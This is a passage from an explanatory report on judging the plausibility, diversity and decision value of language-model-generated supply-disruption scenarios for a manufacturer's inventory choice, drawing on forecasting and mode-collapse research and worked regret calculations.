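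*A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018) explains that d² follows a chi-squared distribution if the variables are normally distributed, so the distance can be converted into a probability. For two variables, the probability of a distance of at least d is e^(−d²/2). This is about 0.36 percent for the first scenario, or once in 280 months. For the second, it is once in roughly six billion months, which is a reason to doubt the assumptions.

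How unusual a given distance is also depends on the number of variables. With ten variables instead of two, a distance of 3.4 or more would occur about a third of the time. An analyst could therefore make a scenario look ordinary by adding variables that stay near their averages. Breuer and colleagues proposed their measure of plausibility partly to avoid this dependence.

A more basic objection is that m and S come from past records, and the managers turned to generated scenarios because those records have gaps. Suppose several governments ban exports at once. The manufacturer waits months for its part, while freight becomes cheap because ships have less to carry. This scenario makes sense, but the formula gives it a distance of 6.7 because waits and freight prices rose together in the past. If the two were uncorrelated under such a ban, the distance would be 4.2 and the scenario would be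 about 700,000 times more probable.

Deo's stretching method produces scenarios more severe than those in the record, but it still takes the directions of stretching from past samples. Analysts can also adjust m and S by hand to allow for events without precedent, in which case the distance measures how well a scenario agrees with the analysts' judgement. The distance is still useful for comparing scenarios with familiar causes. When a scenario has a large distance, managers should ask what new mechanism could explain it before they discard it.

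### Asking a language model for the probability

A language model might be able to estimate a scenario's probability when the historical record cannot provide one. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) adapted the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a quantity separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. It used language models as both the experts and the mediator.

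The researchers needed quantities whose true values were known, so they used the success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks. They hid one result at a time and had five simulated experts estimate it from the rest. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents was off by 12 to 20 points.

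They were also well calibrated, meaning predicted rates closely matched observed ones. To measure this, researchers group forecasts of similar size, compare the average forecast in each group with the observed rate, and average the gaps. This average, called the expected calibration error, was 1.6 to 4.1 points.

The models were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. On one set, the largest error occurred when the hidden agent had outperformed every visible agent. Stress-testing requires this kind of estimate, beyond the range of known cases.

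Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) studied a problem closer to the manufacturer's in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*. They trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on recent news and on monthly indexes of supply disruption for 25 countries and 88 products. The model estimated the probability that an index would jump the following month, and it earned a higher reward for putting more probability on what then happened.

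Training cut the calibration error from 17.4 to 5.3 percentage points. The trained model was also more accurate overall than a constant forecast based on the past rate of jumps, while GPT-5 and the untrained model were not. In the tenth of cases that each model rated riskiest, the trained model was right 35 percent of the time and GPT-5 was right 9 percent of the time.

Turtel and colleagues counted any rise of at least one standard deviation as a disruption, and 10.4 percent of the test cases met that threshold. They also excluded data from before 2022 to avoid the pandemic's extreme volatility. The model therefore learned to predict fairly common rises in a relatively calm period.

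### Why good calibration can hide bad tails

A low calibration error on common events is weak evidence that a model is accurate on rare ones. Suppose a model gives a 0.1 percent chance to each of 100 disruptions whose true chance is 1 percent. Its estimates are too low by a factor of ten, but the error is only 0.9 percentage points, smaller than the best calibration error in the hacking study. There is also a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 disruptions happens, which would make the model look right.

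A small forecasting error can change a decision. The manufacturer's break-even point is a 5 percent chance per year. If the true chance is 6 percent, a forecast that is 5.3 points too low would put it at 0.7 percent and could lead the managers to choose 6 weeks of stock instead of 12.

More capable models do not necessarily make better forecasts. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested about 30 models on forecasting quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall. Each model gave five points of a distribution, including a value that the outcome should exceed only one time in ten.

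The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the models' general capability and their forecasting accuracy. A correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse. In a simulated strategy game, the correlation was +0.67 for the nearest forecasts and −0.42 for the most distant. It was −0.62 for simulated epidemics, but +0.61 for series that grew in a straight line before a similar fall. It was also negative for real data on COVID-19, US house prices before the crash, hyperinflation and measles.

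The more capable models noticed the accelerating growth and extended it too far. In one case from Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation but followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented made the more capable ones better at forecasting COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models could usually identify the crisis when asked.

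Common scoring methods miss this failure. Suppose two models each give a 10 percent chance that freight will cost more than $10,000 a container, but one forecast allows for prices up to $15,000 and the other up to $15 million. If the price ends up at $8,000, a score based only on the $10,000 threshold gives both models the same penalty, (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. A score that covers every threshold penalises the second model far more. In the strategy game, using threshold questions to score the most distant forecasts changed the correlation with capability from −0.42 to +0.45.

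The models in this study are older than today's strongest, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on the newest ones. Most of the tests also minimized step-by-step reasoning, although the effect was stronger (−0.56) in a group of models that used it in the strategy game. Such models can still be useful as generators despite their errors. In the measles data, the more capable models' high estimates came closer to the real peaks of severe seasons but were too high in ordinary ones. A tendency to predict runaway growth may help a model write a severe scenario, but it makes the model bad at judging how likely that scenario is.

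A survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, also finds that calibration is a common problem and that measurement is a central limitation of the field. For now, the managers can ask a model why an event might be more or less likely, but they should not use the probability it gives to choose between 6 and 12 weeks of stock.

Anyone judging a scenario should be especially careful with a model's use of words such as "unlikely". In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated probabilities and had them choose from seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually repeated their choices, but the choices did not reliably follow the size of the probabilities and changed with the subject, such as a flood or a restaurant recommendation. Supplying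 the exact figures did not solve the problem.

### People and models as judges

Expert ratings are the usual alternative, but experts disagree too. Lorenz and Fritz compared their simulated panels with two human panels that had estimated how much AI would help people develop malware. The two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5.0 percentage points. Agreement with one panel is therefore weak evidence that a model is right, because another panel might have answered differently.

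Using several model judges helps mainly if they are different models. In a study of ransomware, Lorenz and Fritz found that when the same model played different experts, their answers differed by 2.4 points at first, but by only 0.5 after they read a summary of one another's views. When two different models played the same expert, their answers differed by 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 afterwards. The managers should therefore use models from different companies and keep their first answers, because agreement reached after sharing views can make a panel look more certain than it should.

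Judges, human or not, also need a separate question for each meaning of "plausible", because a single score from 1 to 5 mixes the meanings. A rater who gives the export-licence scenario a 2 may have found a contradiction, or may never have heard of such a rule. It is more useful to ask each judge to name any fact the scenario contradicts, name the step that fits worst with the rest, and estimate how often that kind of event happens.

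The managers could also check the judges by mixing the generated scenarios with ten real disruptions, with names and dates removed, and ten stories that each contain a deliberate contradiction. The real cases should be obscure, or a model may recognise them. A judge who rejects four of the ten real disruptions is too strict, even if they find every contradiction.

### What a strict filter throws away

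All these checks tend to favour familiar scenarios. Statistical distance penalises patterns missing from the record, an influence table contains only the links someone thought of, and raters find it easier to believe events they have heard of. A stricter filter will therefore reject more of the surprising scenarios the managers wanted.

Suppose a generator writes 100 scenarios, of which 70 are possible and familiar, 10 are possible and unfamiliar, and 20 are impossible. A lenient judge removes 10 of the impossible scenarios and 1 of the unfamiliar ones, while a strict judge removes 19 and 7. The strict judge saves the managers from reading nine more impossible scenarios but loses six more unfamiliar ones that were possible. If even one of those six would have revealed a weakness like the hidden defect, which cost 23.2 million dollars, the lenient judge was the better choice. An automatic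 search for the worst case needs stricter limits, because it will exploit any impossible scenario that gets through.

Consistency rules can also be too strict. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, cites the criticism that such rules may admit very few scenarios or none, and do not guarantee cautious estimates of risk. A crisis may also pass through conditions that cannot last. For example, in the first week after the licensing rule, other buyers may not have reacted, so the other maker still has parts to sell. Cross-impact balance rejects this combination, but a manufacturer with an approved part and a quick purchasing department could use that week to place its order.

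Ross therefore measures how far each scenario is from being consistent, instead of just accepting or rejecting it. The measure is the chosen state's score minus the best alternative's score, which is −3 − 3 = −6 for the spare parts in the manufacturer's example. Ross also draws many random versions of the influence table to find outcomes that are rare under the agreed scores but plausible if some of them are wrong. The managers could do a simple version by changing their least certain scores and keeping any scenario that becomes consistent.

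A filter should delete a scenario only if someone can name a fact it contradicts or a contradiction within it that would last. Low probability is a poor reason, because several unlikely causes can lead to the same loss. Suppose the generator finds 20 independent causes of a disruption of 12 weeks or more, each with a 0.5 percent chance of happening in a given year. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 percent a year, nearly twice the level at which 12 weeks of stock becomes the better choice. A filter that removed every scenario with an annual chance below 1 percent would delete all 20 and leave the managers with no reason to hold more than 6 weeks of stock.

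## How to judge whether a set of scenarios is diverse

The diversity of a set is how much its scenarios differ in what happens and why. Checking each scenario for plausibility doesn't measure this, since 100 scenarios that all describe the same factory fire could each pass. Readers can easily overestimate diversity because a language model can describe one event in many ways.

### Four kinds of difference

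Two scenarios can differ in their wording, in the size of the disruption, in the mechanism behind it and in which decision they harm. Suppose the manufacturer's generator returns these two:

- A fire destroys the supplier's factory, and no parts arrive for ten weeks.
- Flames gut the only plant making the component, which halts deliveries for 70 days.

The sentences share only small words such as "the" and "for". But they describe the same mechanism and length of disruption, and the same loss at each level of stock, so a manager who has read one learns nothing from the other.

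The table shows what happens when other things change. Losses are in millions of dollars.

| Scenario | Difference from the ten-week fire | Loss with 2 weeks of stock | With 6 weeks | With 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same fire in other words | Wording | 16.2 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| A fire that stops deliveries for 14 weeks | Magnitude | 24.2 | 16.6 | 5.2 |
| A ten-week strike at the factory | Mechanism | 16.2 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
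| A flood that closes the port for ten weeks and ruins the stock | Mechanism and decision harmed | 20.2 | 20.6 | 21.2 |

The managers can change a scenario's magnitude by typing another number into their spreadsheet, so they don't need a generator for that. The strike costs exactly as much as the fire, but it may still be useful because unions often announce strikes in advance, which would give the company time to order extra parts. The flood adds the most, since it is the only scenario in the table in which the largest stock is the worst choice.

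### Distance between pairs

The most common measure of diversity is the mean pairwise distance. For n scenarios it is

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs,

where d(i, j) is the distance between scenarios i and j. One simple distance is 1 minus the share of distinct words that two texts have in common, leaving out the small words. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, used this kind of word overlap to compare poems.

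The distance between the two fire sentences is 1, the maximum. A third scenario could be "A strike closes the supplier's factory, and no parts arrive for ten weeks." It shares six of ten distinct words with the first sentence, so their distance is only 0.4. The mean distance across the three pairs is (1 + 0.4 + 1) / 3 = 0.8, which suggests a varied set. But the measure puts the first fire sentence closer to the strike than to the other description of the same fire.

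Researchers therefore usually compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software calculates from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The most common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. Embeddings handle synonyms better, but they also reflect topic and format. Every scenario written for the manufacturer mentions a supplier, a part and a number of weeks, so they will all look fairly similar even if their mechanisms differ.

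### The effective number of mechanisms

If someone labels each scenario with its mechanism, the managers can count instead. Suppose 60 percent of the scenarios are port closures, 20 percent are strikes, 10 percent are fires and 10 percent are storms. With pₖ as the share of mechanism k, the effective number of mechanisms is

N = 1 / Σ pₖ² = 1 / (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 2.4.

The set is therefore about as varied as one with 2.4 equally common mechanisms. The sum of squares, 0.42, is the chance that two scenarios drawn independently have the same mechanism. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) calls this the collision probability and calls N the inverse Simpson index.

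Some studies calculate an effective number from entropy instead, as exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ). For the same four shares, the result is 3.0, because this formula gives rare mechanisms more weight. The managers should use one formula throughout, or they may think that a new prompt has improved the set when only the formula has changed.

Rare mechanisms have little effect on N, although they may be the ones the managers most want. Suppose a closer reading of 100 scenarios shows that only six of the ten "storms" are storms. The other four are an export licence, a hidden defect, a bankruptcy and a shipment held because of insects. The set now has eight mechanisms instead of four, but N is still 2.4, so it makes sense to report the plain count of mechanisms as well.

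The same formula also gives the effective number of best decisions. If holding 12 weeks of stock is the best decision in every scenario, as it was in the export-licence scenario, that number is 1, however many mechanisms the set contains.

All these counts depend on the labels. A strike by dockers and a strike by customs officers could count as one mechanism or two. The managers should write down a rule before they start counting, for example that two scenarios have different mechanisms if the company would need different measures to prevent or shorten them.

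### Whether the generator has run out of ideas

After 100 scenarios, the managers need to decide whether to generate more. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next output will have a new mechanism is

P(new) ≈ n₁ / n,

where n is the number of outputs and n₁ is the number of mechanisms that have appeared exactly once. Four mechanisms appear once among the 100 scenarios, so the chance is about 4 percent. According to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011), I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this kind of problem while trying to break German ciphers in the Second World War.

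The formula works because, if 101 scenarios are in random order, the last one is new when its mechanism appears only once among all 101. The chance of this is the expected share of one-offs. The managers have only 100 scenarios, but that makes little difference to the estimate. Chance affects it more, since another 100 scenarios might easily have contained two one-offs or seven, so the 4 percent is a rough figure.

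At 4 percent, the managers would have to read about 25 more scenarios to find one new mechanism. Changing the prompt might work better. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* uses such estimates to decide which of several sources to query next. If a second prompt produced 15 one-offs in its first 100 scenarios, the managers should run the second prompt again, provided its one-offs make sense.

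The estimate measures how close the generator is to running out of new kinds of scenario. It doesn't measure coverage, which is the share of the decision's possible failures that the set includes. If a generator wrote only about ports, strikes, fires and storms, it would soon have no one-offs left and the estimate would fall to zero, even though export bans, which it never wrote about, would be as likely as before. To judge coverage, the managers need a list from outside the generator, such as disruptions that happened to similar companies. *Polyscene* used real shipping disruptions for this purpose.

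Very fine labels cause the opposite problem. If the managers count every port as a separate mechanism, nearly every scenario will be a one-off, and the generator will seem inexhaustible.

### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Mode collapse is a model's tendency to give the same few answers when many would be acceptable. Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested for it in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) with 100 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 language models and compared the answers' embeddings. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a single request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

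Different models also gave similar answers, and the average similarity for a pair of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time and reported just two main clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They concluded that users could not reliably get diverse answers just by changing how they sample from a model, and that developers would have to change the training.

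In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They argued that a comparison with unrelated answers is too easy, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. In their reanalysis, pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea.

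Some of the original effect remained, since pairs of answers from the 2025 study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled 2,150 of the original answers about time by what each compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent, along with many rarer comparisons. The answers therefore had one dominant comparison and a long tail, rather than two clusters.

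A set in which 90 percent of the scenarios were port closures would still be poor for stress testing, whatever its similarity scores. But the tail of rarer outputs affects the choice of remedy, because it shows that the models already produce some alternatives and that a better prompt might bring out more.

Neither study shows whether people would do better. The river is a very old metaphor for time, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from crowdworkers but left it out because they suspected language models had written most of it.

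### A census of one-word answers

One-word answers avoid the problem with embeddings, because software can check whether two words are the same. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked language models to name one example from each of many categories. The first version, from July 2026, covered 44 models. The October version covered 105 models and 96 categories, with eight runs of each request.

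In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of the answers given. When asked for a tree, the models named "oak" 95 percent of the time. When Parikh let them pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. Models that didn't give the most common answer usually gave the second most common one. For example, "mustard" made up 91 percent of the condiment answers other than ketchup.

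Parikh also asked the 44 original models for an unusual fruit. They named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 when asked simply for a fruit. But durian made up 44 percent of the answers and rambutan 34 percent, and the top three made up 84 percent. By the formula above, the effective number of fruits was only about 3. Managers who ask for "an unusual supply disruption" may likewise get mostly the same few unusual answers, such as a solar storm.

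Unlike the Hivemind studies, the census includes a comparison with people. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had data on both. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of people's first answers. The comparison is only approximate, because the people were US undergraduates in about 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. A broader group would probably have given even more varied answers.

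Longer texts show a similar pattern. Matthews and Hamilton generated 1.1 million poems with 16 models, and every model used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems. Each model had a large vocabulary but used most of it rarely. Some word choices were specific to one family of models. Google's Gemma models used "plea" in 26 to 53 percent of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2 percent.

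None of these studies examined scenarios for stress-testing a decision. The closest evidence is from the G7 experiment, in which the ten scenarios with the largest tail losses all came from one prompt. Stress scenarios might be more varied than one-word answers because writing them involves more choices, or less varied because the prompt fixes so many facts. The managers can find out by running their own prompt 100 times and counting the different mechanisms.

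### Why models settle on a few answers

Part of the cause seems to be a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to prefer the more typical answer, meaning the one to which a model without this training gave a higher probability. Training on such ratings makes typical answers even more common. When several answers are equally good, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

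p^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β,

where p is the original probability, α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour.

Suppose a model originally writes about port closures 40 percent of the time, strikes 30 percent, fires 20 percent and export licences 10 percent. With γ = 3, these shares become 64, 27, 8 and 1 percent, and the effective number of mechanisms falls from 3.3 to 2.0.

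This can't be the whole explanation, because diversity also falls before any training on preferences. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at successive stages of one model's training. It fell from 45.4 percent to 20.8 percent when the model learned from example answers, and then to 10.8 percent after preference training. In three sets of models with published intermediate versions, Parikh found that learning from examples caused the largest shift towards the common answers, though part of that shift is just the model learning to answer a question at all.

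### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Raising the temperature can add far more nonsense than sensible alternatives. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model assigns a probability of 90 percent to one sensible cause, 1 percent to each of nine others, and 1 percent in total to 1,000 nonsensical tokens. At a temperature of 2, the most likely cause falls to 19 percent, while the other nine rise from 9 to 18 percent in total and the nonsense rises from 1 to 63 percent.

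Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied this problem in 14 models and traced it to two faults in the token probabilities. The models gave too much probability to a few valid tokens and didn't reliably rank valid tokens above invalid ones. Software can discard the least likely tokens before sampling, but because of the poor ranking, any cutoff either removes valid tokens or keeps invalid ones.

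The losses in diversity multiply over a long text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove, for an idealised model, that if almost all outputs must be valid, each point where the model has a real choice cuts diversity by roughly half or more. After ten such points, the model effectively uses no more than about one in a thousand of the valid outputs. Larger models had only slightly better rankings.

In one test, the researchers gave a program the number of valid tokens at each step and had it set the cutoff accordingly. This was enough to achieve full diversity without errors when the task was to name a random US state. But nobody has such a number for the next word of a supply-chain scenario. Many users also cannot adjust the temperature, and setting it to zero had no effect on 47 of the 105 models in Parikh's census, as served by their providers.

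### Verbalized sampling and plain lists

In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for five answers with a probability for each. The user can also ask for answers from the tail of the distribution, for example with each probability below 0.10. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for a distribution leads the model to give a typical spread of answers, rather than the single most typical answer it tends to give when asked for only one.

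On poems, stories and jokes, they report 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking for one answer at a time. This result relies on embeddings, but they also had people rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

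For jokes, almost all the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that the probabilities added little. It used simple questions with many correct answers, and compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that just asked for all the answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple prompt covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers, compared with 77.6 percent for the original verbalized-sampling prompt. The managers should probably start with a plain list and add probabilities only if their own counts show a benefit.

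The probabilities don't indicate how likely an event is, but you can use them to adjust how varied the scenarios are. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, asking for answers with lower probabilities gave more varied results.

### Seeds and earlier outputs

Another remedy is to put something different into each prompt. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists a method called String Seed of Thought, which uses random strings of characters as a source of variety. The Wikipedia articles in the negotiation study served a similar purpose. The managers could also have a program draw a cause and a place at random from a table, so the variety doesn't depend on the model choosing randomly.

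Changing only the style of the request seems to do less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied, and the strongest reduced the share of the most common idea. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for a "bold and original" disruption may similarly produce livelier descriptions of a port closure rather than different disruptions.

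The managers can also show the model what it has already written and ask for something else. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having models write 1,000 maths problems and then training smaller models on them. The smaller models' average score was 32.8 percent without the new problems. It fell to 30.6 percent after training on problems written one at a time, but rose to 33.2 percent when the writing model was shown its earlier problems, and to 37.5 percent when it also used verbalized sampling. Better training data is only an indirect sign of diversity, though.

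In a long conversation, a list of the mechanisms already used is easier to manage than the full scenarios. But the Good–Turing estimate no longer works, because it assumes independent samples, as *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) explains. If a model obeys an instruction never to repeat a mechanism, each mechanism will appear only once, and the estimate will be 100 percent until the model runs out of new ones. The managers can avoid this by counting only the first scenario from each of many separate conversations.

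### Several models, or further training

Using several models adds less diversity than you might expect from their number. When Parikh gave each model one vote per category, the effective number of answers averaged 2.2, compared with 8.9 for people. A model that differs from the others can also repeat itself. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs, so it would add one new answer to a set and then repeat it.

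The models furthest from the consensus were mostly ones with little training after the initial stage, or with training for a particular persona. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, was the furthest, and 32 percent of its answers appeared in no other model's output. Parikh checked 22 of those answers and found that 15 were valid. The managers could use such a model to suggest mechanisms, then have a stronger model reject the mistakes and write the scenarios.

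Further training on varied examples can also work. Skobelev and colleagues compared the collision probabilities of four small models with those of people. On survey questions, three of the models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming tasks, some models were too repetitive and others too varied. Training on enough human answers brought the models close to the human level in both cases. The manufacturer has no comparable collection of varied disruptions, and a model trained on its own records would learn to leave out the events missing from them.

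### Choosing a few scenarios from many

Even a varied set of 100 scenarios is too long for most managers to discuss. Abdymomunov, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Market Shock Scenarios*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, propose a way to choose a small subset. Their scenarios come from past market data and statistical models instead of a language model, but the selection method could work for either:

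1. Generate a large number of scenarios.
2. Calculate every bank's loss in every scenario, and keep the worst 1 percent for each bank.
3. Pool these scenarios and sort them into clusters of similar ones.
4. From each cluster, keep the scenario closest to the centre.

The third step uses K-means clustering. The program starts with K centres and assigns each scenario to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its scenarios and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

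In one example, two invented banks face about 300 scenarios for interest rates. The worst 1 percent for each bank is three scenarios. The program sorts these six into two clusters, one in which rates mostly rise and one in which they mostly fall, and keeps one scenario from each. When rates rise, Bank A loses about $1.5 billion and Bank B gains about as much. When they fall, A gains $1.6 billion and B loses $1.3 billion, so testing only one of the scenarios would have made one bank look safe.

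The manufacturer could use its three stock levels in place of the banks. But it should rank the scenarios by regret, because a ranking by loss would put the longest disruptions first at every stock level, at least among scenarios that leave the stock usable. For 12 weeks of stock, the scenarios with the most regret would include the flood that ruins the stock and years in which nothing goes wrong.

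The choice of units can also distort clustering. Suppose each scenario is described by its weeks of disruption and by a 1 if the stock survives or a 0 if it doesn't. A ten-week fire is (10, 1), a twelve-week fire is (12, 1) and a ten-week flood is (10, 0). The ten-week fire is 2 away from the longer fire but only 1 away from the flood, so the program would tend to group it with the flood. Yet with 12 weeks of stock, both fires cost 1.2 million dollars and the flood costs 21.2 million. Clustering the losses at each stock level, or giving the survival of the stock more weight, would avoid this mistake.

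The scenario closest to the centre of a cluster is also its most typical, so the method can discard the unusual scenarios that the managers worked to obtain. Abdymomunov and colleagues acknowledge that the method may overlook risks specific to one bank. They suggest comparing each bank's losses in the chosen scenarios with its losses in the full set of severe ones, and adding scenarios where the two differ widely.

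Picking five of the 100 scenarios at random would be worse, because the managers would have an 81 percent chance of missing all four one-offs. With only eight mechanisms, they don't need clustering. For each mechanism, they can choose the scenario with the most regret for the stock level they currently prefer, then discuss all eight in an afternoon.

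## How to judge whether scenarios improve a decision

A scenario is useful if it changes a decision for the better, or adds a safeguard or warning sign that is worth its cost. After discussing their eight scenarios for an afternoon, the managers might hold more stock, have the engineers approve the other maker's part, or ask someone to watch for a draft of the licensing rule. They might also enjoy the discussion without changing the plan.

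### Realism, approval and improvement

A scenario's usefulness doesn't depend only on how realistic it is. An accurate account of a three-week port strike would change nothing at a company that already holds six weeks of stock. The model made up the 13 weeks of undetected faults in the hidden-defect scenario, but the scenario would still have been useful if it led the managers to ask how the supplier tests its parts.

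Readers' approval is weak evidence too, because managers may praise a scenario for being vivid or for supporting a plan they already like. Experts can also write a reasonable scenario that has little to do with their organisation. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), which covered 110 banks, reports that in some cases a bank's simulations had no clear connection to its most important and vulnerable portfolios.

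If a₀ is the decision before the managers read the scenarios and a₁ is the decision afterwards, then

improvement = E[L(a₀, s)] − E[L(a₁, s)],

where E is the average over everything that could happen, weighted by its true probability. Suppose the managers move from 6 to 12 weeks of stock because of a scenario with a 14-week disruption, and every other disruption lasts 6 weeks or less. If the true chance of the long disruption is 10 percent a year, their average loss falls from 2.2 to 1.6 million dollars a year. If the true chance is 1 percent, it rises from 0.76 to 1.24 million. The same scenario, read by the same people, does good in one case and harm in the other.

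The managers can record what the scenarios changed, although they can't calculate the improvement directly because they don't know the true probability. Before reading the scenarios, they write down the stock level, safeguards and warning signs they would choose. Afterwards, they write down their choices again and note which scenario prompted each change.

### Regret with and without the long disruption

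Regret lets them compare the choices without probabilities. Suppose they consider disruptions of 1, 5 and 14 weeks. In the 5-week disruption, holding 2 weeks of stock leads to a loss of $6.2 million, and holding 6 weeks leads to a loss of $0.6 million, the lowest of the three choices. The regret from holding 2 weeks is the difference, $5.6 million. The table gives all the regrets in millions of dollars.

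| Stock | 1 week of disruption | 5 weeks | 14 weeks | Largest regret without the 14-week scenario | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0 | 5.6 | 19.0 | 5.6 | 19.0 |
| 6 weeks | 0.4 | 0 | 11.4 | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| 12 weeks | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A common rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Without the 14-week scenario, the choice is 6 weeks of stock, with a largest regret of 0.4 million. Adding this scenario changes the choice to 12 weeks, with a largest regret of 1.0 million.

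The managers can test the other scenarios the same way, by removing one at a time and checking whether the choice changes. Removing either the 1-week or the 5-week disruption leaves 12 weeks as the best choice, so neither affects the decision. This check can mislead when two scenarios are alike. If the set also contained a 15-week disruption, removing either of the long disruptions alone would not change the choice, but removing both would.

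### The 5 percent threshold

The table shows that the 14-week scenario matters, but the managers still need to know whether to change the plan. The larger stock costs an extra 0.6 million a year and saves 12 million in a 14-week disruption. If every other disruption lasts at most 6 weeks, the larger stock is the better choice when the annual chance of a 14-week disruption is above 5 percent.

This threshold can be more useful than an estimate of the chance. Managers who put the chance at 8 percent and 30 percent should both choose 12 weeks, while those who put it at 1 percent and 3 percent should both choose 6 weeks. They need to settle a disagreement only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of 5 percent, and they can then look for evidence on whether the chance is above 5 percent. A language model's estimate of 2.3 percent would be more exact, but the managers would have no good reason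 to trust it.

The threshold also shows which details are worth checking. If a week of standstill cost 4 million instead of 2 million, the threshold would fall to 2.5 percent. If the disruption lasted 8 weeks instead of 14, the larger stock would save only 4 million and the threshold would rise to 15 percent. But the threshold stays at 5 percent for any disruption of 12 weeks or more, so the managers don't need to argue about whether a licensing office would take 14 weeks or 20.

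A scenario can be more useful for the safeguard it suggests than for its effect on the stock level. Suppose approving the other maker's part, and keeping it approved, costs 0.3 million a year. In the export-licence scenario, having that approval cuts the gap in deliveries from 15 weeks to one, which saves 18 million for a company with 6 weeks of stock. The approval is therefore worth its cost if the annual chance of such a disruption is above 0.3 / 18, or about 1.7 percent. This assumes the other maker still has parts to sell, which it would not if every buyer turned to it at once.

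Waiting for a warning sign before buying extra stock can cost even less. Suppose a draft licensing rule appears in one year out of ten, and a long disruption follows one draft in five. The annual chance of the disruption is 2 percent, too low to justify holding 12 weeks of stock every year. But the managers could hold 6 weeks and buy another 6 only when a draft appears. The extra stock would cost 0.06 million a year on average and save 0.24 million. The plan works only if the draft appears early enough for the extra parts, which take 5 weeks to ship, to arrive before the disruption starts, so the managers should check how long past drafts took to become law.

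### Overspending on an invented disaster

Minimax regret gives a scenario the same weight whether it happens once in ten years or once in ten thousand. Suppose the generator adds a 30-week closure of every port in the supplier's country, and the managers add the option of holding 26 weeks of stock. The largest regret from holding 12 weeks of stock rises to 26.6 million, compared with 2.4 million for 26 weeks, so the rule now selects 26 weeks, which costs 1.4 million a year more than 12.

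If such a closure happens once in 500 years, and every other disruption lasts less than 12 weeks, the extra stock saves an average of 0.056 million a year. If the managers bought it because of one frightening scenario from a language model, they would be spending 25 times what the protection is worth.

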